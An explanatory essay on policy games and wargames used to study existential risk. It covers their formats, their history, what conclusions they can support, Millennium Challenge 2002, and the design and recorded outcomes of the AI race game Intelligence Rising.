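# Policy games and simulations in existential-risk research

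## What a policy game is and how a session runs

A policy game is an exercise in which players take the roles of governments, companies or other actors and make decisions that affect what they face next. The players are usually people but can be software. Armies have trained officers this way for two centuries, and emergency planners and corporate strategists later adopted the method. Researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) started using it more recently. They use it mostly for advanced AI and engineered pandemics, where they have no past case of the kind they fear and where much may depend on what a few ministers and company heads do under pressure.

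### Kinds of game, and what lies outside them

The vocabulary comes largely from the armed forces and is used loosely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a wargame as a model of warfare in which events "affect, and are affected by, the decisions made by the players". This mutual influence is central to every policy game. A wargame is a policy game about conflict between opposing sides, military or political. Other writers prefer "simulation gaming" or "policy exercise", and Duke and Geurts's *Policy Games for Strategic Management* treats "policy exercise" and "policy game" as synonyms.

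A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game of a few hours in which players talk through their response to a scenario, the fictional situation and background that the organisers give them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places it between two other formats. A full-scale wargame lasts days and can take a year to plan. A "decision game" takes an hour or two. The facilitator, who runs the session, reads out a prompt and asks the players what they would do and why, but their answers usually don't affect what happens next.

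Role-play, in which a player acts as the person on the role sheet would act, is an ingredient of nearly all these formats and can also stand alone. In a matrix game, as the Ministry of Defence describes it, a player proposes an action and gives several specific reasons why it would succeed. The others argue against it for a limited time, and an umpire decides. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the same term for games that score actions in a grid, according to the resources behind them, so it pays to check which kind an organiser means.)

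Computer simulations are closely related to policy games. *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?* (Parson, 1996) repeats a classic division of exercises into all-person, person-machine and all-machine. In an all-machine simulation, the program determines what every actor does, so there are no human players who might change their minds.

A written scenario differs from a game because one author or committee decides everyone's moves. In a game, the scenario is only the starting position. Herman Kahn made written scenarios a planning tool at RAND, the American research organisation, in the 1960s, and Royal Dutch Shell made them famous in business with its handling of the 1973 oil crisis. A game also differs from a forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome, whereas a single run (one complete playing of a game) produces one path among many. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*,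 proposes making forecasts from games by counting outcomes across sessions. If four out of five sessions end in a strike, the forecast is an 80 percent chance of a strike.

People most often confuse policy games with game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Suppose two laboratories can each pause or race. A game theorist assigns each laboratory a number for each of the four possible outcomes, then calculates which pairs of choices are stable, meaning that neither laboratory would gain by switching alone. In a policy game, players can propose options that nobody listed in advance, so the head of one laboratory may offer to merge with the other. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that gaming "is not a solution method".

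### One session, from briefing to debrief

The following session is invented. It lasts three hours and involves a facilitator, a note-taker and six players in three teams of two. Two teams play the governments of neighbouring countries, Arland and Besk. The third plays Tessel, a company whose AI system balances the electricity supply in both countries.

The facilitator hands each player a role sheet, then a one-page scenario. In the scenario, the system cut power to four million people for nine hours last night, and nobody knows whether the cause was a fault, an attack or behaviour that the system's makers never intended. Tessel's head of engineering also has a private note on her role sheet that one of her staff reported a similar fault a month ago. Armstrong recommends handing out the roles before the scenario, and cites an experiment on a law case in which 47 pairs who read their roles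 before the facts reached different outcomes from 47 pairs who read the facts first.

Then the teams negotiate for fifteen minutes. Arland's energy minister wants the system's logs. Tessel's chief executive privately offers them if Arland does not order a shutdown. Besk's players can see the two talking but cannot hear them.

Each team now writes down one public and one secret action. Arland announces an inquiry and secretly takes the deal. Tessel apologises in public and secretly assigns three engineering teams to find the fault. Besk suspends Tessel's licence and secretly orders its intelligence service to copy the company's AI model. Teams may choose almost any plausible action. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe encouraging players in their own games to make roughly one action in ten something they thought had only a 10 percent chance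 of happening in reality.

The facilitator collects the slips and decides what the actions lead to, a step called adjudication. Besk's suspension needs no dice because a government can do that, but she rules that manual control of the grid is slow and that Besk will have rolling blackouts. For Tessel's search, she throws one die for each of the three engineering teams, and they find the fault if any die shows a six. The chance of that is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42 percent. She throws no sixes, so the teams don't find it. She gives Besk's theft one chance in three, throws a five, which is a success, and passes Besk a note saying that it has the model. Then she reads out a "world update" containing only what everyone would know.

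The second turn opens with an inject, which is news that the organisers introduce during play. A newspaper has the engineer's month-old warning. The facilitator wrote the inject before the session, but its effect depends on what the players have done. Arland's minister has been withholding the logs and must now explain why. Besk's experts could find the fault in their stolen copy, but Besk can't publish the finding without admitting the theft. If Arland had publicly demanded the logs, the same inject would have hurt only Tessel.

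After the third turn the facilitator stops play and reveals the secret actions. In the debrief, the players say what surprised them and where they think she got it wrong. Tessel's team objects that three groups of engineers would surely have found the fault within a week, and the note-taker writes down the objection, which may change the rule next time. Avin and colleagues hold a debrief straight after play partly to check the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. Parson sees the debrief as a defence against overly strong conclusions, because people who have just lived through a vivid story tend to trust it too much. The organisers then write an after-action report on what the players did and what they conclude from it.

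In large games, several people or groups share the facilitator's work. A sponsor sets the question, a director is responsible for the design, and a separate group of umpires, often called the white cell, adjudicates.

### Three ways of deciding what happens

The facilitator above used expert judgement for the blackouts and dice for the engineers. The choice between these methods shapes the kind of game more than anything else does.

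A facilitator using expert judgement can handle any action a player invents without a rulebook. Avin and colleagues worked this way for the first two years of their project and found that results depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the three facilitators of a later version with more rules still differed over matters such as how to resolve the nationalisation of a company. Two runs under different facilitators are therefore partly different games. Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, record the old complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. Judging on the spot is also hard when one action concerns semiconductor supply and the next an election.

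Fixed rules with dice move that work to the design stage. Players can inspect the rules, and a designer can calculate the odds in advance, as with Tessel's 42 percent. Two runs with identical decisions may still diverge because of the dice. Once the rules exist, play can start quickly. At ten on the morning of Iraq's attack in August 1990, the US Joint Staff asked Mark Herman, designer of the commercial board game *Gulf Strike*, for a wargame of the crisis. By three that afternoon he had adapted his game and begun to play. But rules cover only what the designer foresaw. Some of the players whom Avin and colleagues observed bypassed the rules for AI research and proposed new products or founded new organisations. When players do this, somebody again has to judge the outcome.

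Many organisers compromise by letting the umpire overrule the dice. The Ministry of Defence warns that an umpire who keeps nudging results towards the average will hide how badly a plan copes with bad luck.

A computer model is the most repeatable of the three. It can return the same result for the same input and can run again with one assumption changed, but it takes much more time and money to set up. How realistic it is depends on the question. A model of the grid could calculate how many homes lose power when Besk suspends the licence, but it could not predict whether Arland's minister will keep a secret. In the climate models that Parson reviewed, strategy appeared only as an outside assumption, for example that all nations cut emissions by 20 percent. He also found that models are awkward to use during play, because players tend either to ignore them or to make them the centre of attention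 and ask for more runs than the system can handle. Even with a computer, only the adjudication is repeatable, because the players will still choose differently next time.

### From Kriegsspiel to RAND

In the 1820s two Prussian officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres, which they called *Kriegsspiel*, or wargame. In 1824 they showed it to General von Müffling, the chief of the Prussian General Staff, who declared, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" and recommended it to the whole army. The classic form uses three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires, who tell each side only what it could have known. Besk's private note in the invented session follows the same principle.

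Other armies copied the Prussians and began using games to study larger questions. In 1905 Major General Grierson of the British Army spent five months on a game about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Wargaming peaked between the world wars and during World War II, then declined, partly because operations research, the mathematical analysis of military problems, seemed to have proved effective during the war.

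Meanwhile, social scientists at RAND were adapting the method to diplomacy. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) describe a procedure for studying foreign affairs that RAND's Social Science Division had been developing for five years. They valued it for teaching, finding research problems, and testing a strategy before "the test made by history itself". Modern AI games are more like these political games than the Prussian staff's map exercises. Parson describes recurring waves of enthusiasm for such games from the 1960s on, with harsh evaluations in between.

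### Why researchers on existential risk took up the method

In July 2017, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk tried out a role-play on AI strategy that later grew into the game *Intelligence Rising*. To justify the method, Avin and colleagues took three conditions from a 1996 book chapter by Parson and two from Armstrong.

Parson's first condition is that key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents. In a working paper from the same year, he explains why ordinary analysis fails in such cases. An analyst can project how many actors in a well-behaved market will react without thinking about strategy. This doesn't work when there are only a few large actors, each making a handful of big choices. For example, assessing an American carbon tax requires considering what OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel,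 would do. A race between a few AI companies and two or three governments looks much more like the carbon tax case than like a well-behaved market.

The second condition is that the options are ambiguous or poorly known. Parson retells the economist Thomas Schelling's account of a crisis game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran. During play, a military planner realised that Tehran held ten times more usable jet fuel than anyone had thought, because households there cooked with kerosene. The third condition is that large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. In a 1990 simulation of a reform of Britain's health service, the new purchasing bodies ran short of money and pressed hospitals to lower the quality of care. The simulation showed that the new institutions needed to agree on measures of quality beforehand. A pandemic response could likewise fail where health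 ministries, vaccine makers and border agencies have to work together.

Armstrong adds two conditions, that the players should expect large changes and that the deciders should be in conflict. Experts do well with small changes, which fall within their experience, but badly with large ones. Conflict matters to Armstrong because experts are probably better at identifying what should happen than what will. He counts parties as in conflict even if they share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, as governments might over how to contain an outbreak. Avin and colleagues also want conflict, but their reason is that rivalry pushes players towards surprising ideas.

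Advanced AI seems to meet all five conditions, but some of the problems it raises may be too novel for games to be useful. Parson thought games were useful for problems of intermediate novelty, which are new combinations of things people already partly understand. Export controls and arms agreements fit that description. An AI system far more capable than any person may not, because players have little relevant experience to draw on.

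The other difficulty is that Parson and Armstrong disagree about how many parties a game should have. Parson recommends games where many organisations interact, while Armstrong expects role-play to work best, relative to other methods, with two parties and to lose its advantage as more are added. His example is the mock convention at Washington and Lee University, where students playing state delegations tried to predict a party's presidential nominee. Over the period when opinion polls also existed, the convention and the polls were each right eight times out of twelve. The two disagree partly because Armstrong wants accurate forecasts and Parson wants to find neglected possibilities. Designers still have to choose how many parties to include. *Intelligence Rising* has four teams, representing two states and two technology companies, which keeps it playable but leaves out most of the organisations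 that made Parson want a game.

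## What can be inferred from a game

Whether a game supports a claim depends on what its designers built it to do and on how strong the claim is. The three-hour blackout session can support the claim that a minister who makes a private deal with a company may come to regret it, but not that ministers who do so usually regret it or that the next one will.

### Games for different purposes

Elizabeth Bartels, a game designer at RAND, sorted policy games into four kinds in a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. A system exploration game draws out what experts believe about how a problem works and how it may develop. An alternative conditions game compares the decisions people make in different circumstances. In an innovation game, players look for options that break with current practice. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what players do against a standard.

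A teaching game succeeds if the players learn something, so the teacher may steer the story towards the lesson. This makes the story poor evidence of what would really happen. In an experimental game, researchers run the game many times in versions that differ in one feature, assign players to the versions at random and record their choices in a form that can be counted.

| Kind of game | A question it could address |
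|---|---|
| System exploration | If a widely used AI system failed, which public services would fail next? |
| Alternative conditions | Do health ministers report an outbreak sooner if other countries have promised to keep their borders open? |
| Innovation | How could two rival governments check that both have paused AI training? |
| Evaluation | Does a ministry's crisis team keep to its own outbreak plan? |
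| Teaching | How does an outbreak alert get from a hospital to the minister? |
| Experimental | Do teams retaliate more often when they know who carried out a cyberattack? |

The sponsor's question also limits what a game can produce. Bartels's *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks, advises sponsors that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones tend to produce specific hypotheses. In both cases, someone still has to test the result.

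### Five claims and the evidence they need

The most modest claim a game can support is that something could happen. One run is enough to show this, provided that the real actor could have taken every step. Somebody has to check those steps afterwards. Besk's theft of the AI model counts as an example only if a real intelligence service could copy a model in the time available. The facilitator's ruling that the theft had a one-in-three chance of success is not evidence that one could.

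A single run can also be enough to identify an option or problem that nobody had listed, but the organisers need a list to compare it with, preferably one they wrote before play. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to formally request federal help in a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive. The agency can confirm this by looking up the rule, without repeating the game.

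Showing that an outcome happens often in a game takes many runs. If only 5 percent of runs ended in war, a single run would still have a 5 percent chance of ending in war, so one such result is very little evidence about the rate. Ten wars in ten independent runs are much better evidence, but they would still occur about 5 percent of the time if the true rate were 74 percent, since 0.74¹⁰ is roughly 0.05. Applying the game's rate to real crises takes a further argument that the game and its players resemble them.

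Runs are also rarely independent. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists each built games about nuclear weapons and international politics. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. A count of launches in either group's games would therefore have partly reflected who was playing. *Intelligence Rising* has a similar problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, drawing on 43 runs, report that its teams often reach the most advanced AI at the same time. But facilitators filled in the standard record for only 17 of those runs, and the three people who recalled and sorted the patterns had both helped design the game and run it.

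A frequent result is more convincing when it goes against what the organisers were trying to produce. In an interview held by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a participant in Cold War crisis games recalls expecting it to be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The organisers watched the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, because they expected the important decisions to be made there, but after many games nothing much had ever happened there.

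Counting results across different games is even worse. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a result more weight the more games it appeared in. The organisation's data were mostly comments from senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend one game after another. He also imagines two games in which several ships of a new type sink. One is designed to test how well the ships defend themselves, while in the other the umpires sink them to give the command staff reports to handle. Nobody could learn anything about the ships by adding the sinkings together. Rubel would combine games without counting, for example by taking a flaw in command arrangements from one and a weapons shortage from another.

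To show that changing X changes Y, researchers need to compare runs with and without the change. Suppose they run a crisis ten times, five with a hotline between the two leaders and five without. War breaks out in one run with the hotline and three without it. This difference could easily be chance. If the hotline did nothing and four of the ten groups were going to fight anyway, random assignment would put at most one of those four in the hotline runs about 26 percent of the time (66 of 252 possible assignments). Convincing evidence would require more runs or a bigger difference.

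*Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes a RAND game designed so that researchers could record play, change key variables and run it again. Differences between runs may still come from the players, though, because returning players remember the first run and new players bring different habits. Games work best as experiments when the behavior under study actually occurs during play. If officers pass real messages over a real network during an imaginary war, Rubel would treat the data on how they communicate as experimental, but not the data on who wins.

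A claim that something will happen needs a track record, in which earlier forecasts from the same kind of game have been compared with real events, and a single run cannot provide one. Armstrong's method of counting strikes across sessions is an attempt at forecasting, and whether it can work depends largely on whether players decide as real leaders would. Most people who run wargames claim less. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford that is building an archive of wargames, says that games do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can explain how and why an outcome came about. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, says that a game cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform, and recommends combining games with modelling and field exercises.

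### Schelling's argument, and the careful scenario writer

If one run mostly supports claims about what is possible and what people have overlooked, the obvious question is why anyone needs a game to find such things. Thomas Schelling's best-known answer comes from a 1987 essay that the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he wrote, they are unable "to draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Written out in full, the argument goes something like this:

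1. An analyst working alone can examine only the possibilities that occur to them.
2. Some possibilities that matter would never occur to them, and trying harder will not produce a complete list.
3. In a game, other people choose moves from different positions, with different information and aims.
4. Some of those moves will be ones the analyst would never have thought of.
5. A game can therefore show the analyst possibilities they would not have reached alone.

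By definition, nobody can list what would never occur to them. Whether the other players will think of anything different is an empirical matter, and sometimes they won't. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, imagine designing a game about the war in Iraq. The designers would include alliances, insurgents and public services, but probably not American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, because it was so far from how they saw their own side. Players with the same background would miss it too. Perla and McGrady warn that even expert teams playing the enemy are "slaves to their own worldviews". This is a practical worry for games about AI. Organisers of *Intelligence Rising* recruited groups largely by word of mouth, and the players clustered in circles already interested in AI strategy and risk.

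One objection to the conclusion is that a careful scenario writer could also ask colleagues for ideas, work through the crisis from each side in turn and give the draft to hostile readers. The argument requires only a second mind, which need not be playing a game. The story of the kerosene in Tehran supports this objection, because anyone told to inventory the city's fuel could have found it. Conversable Economist makes a related point about economic models, that using even a simple model of supply and demand makes people consider reasons for a price change that they might otherwise have missed. Schelling conceded part of the objection. Games motivate people and let officials try out policies they would not want to propose seriously, but he granted that these merits gave no reason why ordinary analysis could not, in principle, reach the same insights.

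Schelling gave a better reply earlier, in 1964, when he, Robert Levine and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts circulated inside RAND. RAND published the exchange in 1991, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a post on the gaming blog A Horse of Peas. In the excerpts quoted there, Schelling defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which has full access to the other's plans or information. This separation can produce bluffs, threats and honest misunderstandings, which he thought a single person or a team working together could not generate. He compared a person writing alone to an artist who has hidden a face in a drawing. The artist cannot tell how hard the face is to find, because he can't stop seeing it.

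Someone writing the blackout story knows that Arland and Tessel were privately discussing the logs, and so will struggle to judge how suspicious their conversation looked to Besk. The writer could show the scene to someone who doesn't know and ask for a guess. But if that person then has to act on the guess, and somebody else has to respond without knowing why they acted, the writer is running a game.

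So the objection holds for neglected facts and many neglected options, because a good writer with good critics could find them, but not for misunderstandings between parties who know different things. Schelling's argument leaves open how often players find something important that they would have missed writing alone. A trial could measure this by having some experts play a game while others write separately for the same number of hours, then asking outsiders to rate the ideas without knowing which group produced them.

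### When knowledge from a game is valid

Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, calls knowledge valid if it corresponds to the world closely enough to help solve problems. By this standard, a game doesn't have to copy reality. Chess leaves out nearly everything about war, yet many generals have thought it good preparation. Adding detail can make a game less useful if it hides the relationship the game is meant to show.

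Rubel takes his account of where games belong from John Hanley, who ranked problems by how uncertain they are. At one end, an engineer knows all the elements and can calculate the answer. Next come problems that involve chance, as when a navy knows the odds that a submarine is in each part of the sea, and then problems that involve the free choices of opponents. At the far end, people understand so little about important parts of the problem that they can't describe it in any of these ways. Rubel thinks that much of war is at this end and that some of its problems can only be studied with games. However, the knowledge gained from games is conditional. He calls it "indicative" because a game can suggest possibilities and likely links between causes and effects, but somebody must then judge whether they hold outside the game.

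Rubel adapts a method for analysing games from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who studied battles by establishing the facts, tracing effects back to causes and assessing the means each side chose. An analyst applying it to a game asks which player decisions and umpire rulings produced an outcome. Rubel doesn't count an event as a game if its transcript contains only discussion, with no moves or consequences.

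Tracing causes also reveals what he calls artefacts, which are faults in the simulation that corrupt its causes and effects. For example, an umpire may look up a result in the wrong table. Players also cause artefacts because they tend to take more risks than real commanders, since no lives are at stake, no subordinates are protesting, and nothing comes after the final turn. A game about an AI race that stops when somebody builds AGI gives its players the same reason to gamble at the end.

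Dice can have a similar effect. In one classroom game, a weak fleet needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and it scored five hits in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about three in ten thousand. The freak result would hardly matter over a thousand runs, but organisers run most games once, and everything the players do after such a result follows from it.

How much analysts can infer from a game's outcome depends on how the game is adjudicated. Rubel thinks that if good rules decide everything, analysts can usefully work backwards from the result. Umpires who judge freely may decide what the story needs next and then invent battle results to produce it. Such a game can still reveal a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show who would win.

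Rubel saw organisers draw the wrong lesson from the Naval War College's annual Global War Game in 2000. The scenario required one side, Blue, to react very fast to avoid catastrophic losses. A small group of experts played Blue's national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made quick and aggressive decisions. Blue struck first and won easily. The official judgement was that networked computers had made command faster and that this was a very good thing. Rubel rejects that judgement because he thinks no real national leadership would have made decisions the way the group did.

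### Why games work on players

Perla and McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, try to explain why games affect players so strongly by comparing games with stories. Someone reading a novel believes it for a moment, then discounts it as fiction, and has little reason to check it more carefully because a novel, unlike a game, doesn't require them to act. In a game, the designers supply part of the story, which Perla and McGrady call the presented narrative, and the players create the rest, the constructed narrative, through what they say and decide. In their account, players suspend disbelief when they take on a role and again when they make decisions in it, and come away with a "synthetic experience" that is closer to having lived through something than to having read about it.

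The laboratory evidence for this is thin. In one experiment, students read either a plain account of how George Washington became president or one that made his election seem uncertain. The second group took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, as if the story had briefly made them doubt it. Perla and McGrady themselves say that the experiment "doesn't prove much", and it tested reading rather than playing. Their historical cases are mixed. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but a 2004 game at the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina.

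If the account is right, it also explains how a game can mislead, since players will feel the story just as strongly when its facts are wrong. Perla and McGrady give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise on a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, a figure Perla and McGrady think was far too high. Former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, later told Congress that he had "determined from our wargame" that the country was unprepared. In 1964, Levine had already raised Parson's worry about overtrusting a vivid story. He also feared that readers would mistake a game's result for a policy conclusion if its wording allowed it. A player's conviction after the debrief is therefore poor evidence for any of the five claims. The organisers still have to trace what caused the outcome and check the facts that went into it.

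### Millennium Challenge 2002

Bartels calls Millennium Challenge 2002 a "famously failed wargame". The US military's Joint Forces Command ran it in the summer of 2002 to try out new ways of fighting, at a cost of about $250 million. It combined a computer simulation with thousands of troops in the field. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side, which represented a country in the Persian Gulf region.

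The usual account comes largely from Van Riper. He expected the Americans to intercept his electronic communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When an American fleet approached, he attacked first with a mass of missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank at least sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers refloated the fleet and restarted play. They also restricted Van Riper's side, which, for example, had to expose air defences to attack and could not shoot down certain aircraft bringing in American troops. He gave up his command partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted an American victory. Joint Forces Command denied fixing the result. Its officers replied that the purpose was to try out concepts, and that paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out a live landing, which could not go ahead if the fleet stayed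 sunk.

Umpires are sometimes right to bring ships back. When Japanese officers rehearsed the 1942 attack on Midway, their umpires revived a carrier that American bombers had sunk in the game. Historians have often cited this as a sign of arrogance, but Rubel defends the umpires because an unlikely dice roll had given a hit to a type of bomber that rarely hit ships. He faults the planners for ignoring a question raised in the same game about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet during the attack. Taking the question seriously would have meant admitting that the plan might not achieve surprise.

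By the same standard, Joint Forces Command had a reasonable case for restarting the game, as long as it kept what it had learned from the first attack. It had a much weaker case for treating the later American victory as support for its concepts, because the controllers had ruled out some of the moves most likely to defeat them. The victory doesn't show that American forces would win, or even win often. Comparing play before and after the restart doesn't show what any one restriction did either, because the controllers changed several things at once and everybody had already seen the first attack.

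The game exposed a problem missing from the American plan, an opponent who avoids using radio and strikes first. Refloating the ships in the reset did not make that problem less real. The game supports the further claim that such an attack could sink sixteen ships only if the simulation represented the missiles and the fleet's defences well enough, which engineers could check without running the game again.

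## The rules and results of Intelligence Rising, an AI race game

The controllers of Millennium Challenge changed the rules during play, and a general complained. Designers can have the same influence much less visibly by writing the rules beforehand. *Intelligence Rising*, a game about a race to build advanced AI, is a good case to study because its makers ran it 43 times in four years and wrote openly about what they had built into it. Many of its results are striking, but some are close to restatements of the rules.

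### From free-form play to written rules

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page at Oxford and Shahar Avin at Cambridge created the July 2017 role-play. Avin's institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), traces the game on its *Intelligence Rising* page to a three-person role-play that Avin joined while visiting Oxford and that "did not end well". Avin spent the next two years developing the exercise with James Fox of Oxford and Ross Gruetzemacher, whose doctoral dissertation was about forecasting transformative AI.

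In this period Avin and colleagues held more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 people. Players chose their own roles, which included ministers, soldiers, company heads, campaigners and EU officials. In one run, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, most people content because of a universal basic income, and China preparing to found a small city on Mars. Newspapers in the story reported that somebody had built AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people). Their sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent. Avin and colleagues could explore many futures this way, but they found it hard to identify patterns across them.

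So in September 2019 they held a five-day workshop in Oxford with several others, including Eran Dror and Anders Sandberg, and wrote a structured version. It had eight players in four pairs: the American president and secretary of defense, their Chinese counterparts, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company. After another workshop in February 2020, they had to make an online version because of the pandemic, and Lara Mani, Markus Salmela, Eran Aviram and Craig Chirouaki-Lewin joined the work. This version added conditions for winning and losing. Its main rules stayed the same throughout the 43 runs, although some groups played Microsoft or Baidu instead of the original companies.

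The makers designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching. CSER says its first purpose is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams and to students. Radically transformative AI is the most advanced level of AI in the game, with effects comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

### What happens in a turn

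Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. A session has four to six turns and lasts about four hours, including the introduction and debrief. Teams begin a turn by negotiating with whomever they like. Each team then commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. An action can be almost anything the team could plausibly do. At least one must be public, according to the makers' slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. The limit of two is meant to make attention scarce. A government that uses one action on an election and another on a trade dispute has none left for AI.

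Every team also assigns its AI researchers, called "talent", to projects on a technology tree, either openly or in secret. The tree is a chart of inventions in which teams must complete earlier ones to unlock later ones. It has two lanes, one for progress in language and in modelling the world, and the other for systems that learn by trial and reward in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth level, a team can build radically transformative AI as either AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together can do as much.

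Inventions give teams resources for further inventions. In the slides' examples, a general language model gives its owner one more unit of talent, a product that completes text adds one to the budget, and automated propaganda adds one to soft power. Soft power is the ability to persuade and attract, hard power is military force, and cyber power covers hacking and defending against it. Teams use these powers to carry out their policy actions. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a five or a six is a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance. With three dice and only one success needed, the chance is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 percent.

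Two other rules affect everybody. Global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls when the United States and China act against each other, or when nobody deals with "concerns", the game's term for problems caused by AI products. Job losses or disinformation would be typical concerns. The United States also holds an election every second turn, which the facilitator decides with a die, taking into account factors such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy. The American team may then have to play a president from the other party.

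This imaginary turn combines the examples of players' actions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give. Alphabet publicly opens research centres in Europe and Africa. Tencent runs a recruitment drive through its popular video games. The American government offers more visas to AI researchers. China secretly sends hackers into Alphabet to copy its research, and the dice roll succeeds. The facilitator tells only the Chinese team, so Alphabet's players start the next turn believing that they are two years ahead.

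A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, or if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops this kind of AI without sufficient safety measures.

### The safety roll at the end

The technology tree includes safety research, and a team that has done more of it should have a better chance of deploying a safe system. A die roll usually decides whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for all of them.

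Suppose, for illustration, that each system is safe with probability 0.8. The chance of a good ending is then 0.8 with one deployer, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with two, and 0.8³, or about 0.51, with three. For three deployers to have a 0.8 chance of a good ending, each system would have to be safe with probability of about 0.93, the cube root of 0.8, so every team would have to cut its chance of failure from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

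This calculation and the separate rolls both treat the failures as independent. If all three companies relied on the same safety method, and it worked for all of them or none, the chance of a good ending would stay at 0.8 however many of them deployed. Real systems would probably fall between these two cases. Shared failures matter in this game because theft is so common, and a team that deploys a copy of its rival's model has presumably copied the flaws too.

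The rule about separate rolls therefore guarantees that endings get worse as more teams deploy, even if no player does anything foolish. The runs can add information about how often several teams reach the end together and what they do then.

### Who played, and who remembered it

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated the 43 runs, sometimes together, between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. Five runs, with 20 to 60 participants each, took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and includes many people who work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 participants. Seven of these groups were think tanks or charities, seven were university courses, six were student groups, six were training courses outside universities, four were AI companies and two were insurers.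 Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't list governments as a type of group, though they describe three groups only as "other".

The players knew more about AI than most people do. In at least ten runs, more than half the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen, more than half were training to do so. About half the runs (21) were in the United Kingdom.

The record of those 200 hours is thin. For the 26 runs without a completed standard form, the facilitators relied on memory, helped in some cases by a report they had written for the client. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated, reminded each of the three facilitators of their own forms. Each then separately wrote down the insights and recurring storylines that came to mind. They put these on virtual sticky notes and sorted them into groups together. They ended up with twelve clusters for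 recurring storylines and behaviour, which they describe mostly with words such as "often", "usually" and "in quite a few games". The paper gives so few counts that readers cannot calculate how much more often one thing happened than another.

### What players tended to do

When companies did their research in public, they almost always began to race. Company players spent much of the negotiating time telling both governments how important AI safety was. They then put most of their researchers on advancing the technology and turned to the missing safety work shortly before deployment, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Avin and colleagues had seen something similar in the earliest structured runs, where players kept pursuing more advanced technology even when its value was unclear and previous advances had proved risky.

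A lead in the race was hard to keep. The facilitators remember the theft of AI models or research secrets as one of the most common events. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a successful theft on the last turn could erase years of advantage, which is one reason several teams often finished together. In quite a few runs the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying, and a few runs included the use of nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improved an ending. They also noticed that building up hard power seemed less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because armies, unlike hacking units, grow in public.

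Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI depends on, came up often. In around a third of the more recent runs, China invaded to get more computing power and took over the island's main chip manufacturer. This set American companies back significantly, but it only slowed AI progress and generally did not decide the game.

The players representing the Chinese government and Tencent tended to sit at the same table and plan as one team, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies also cooperated with the US government, but they expected something in return and more often acted without its knowledge.

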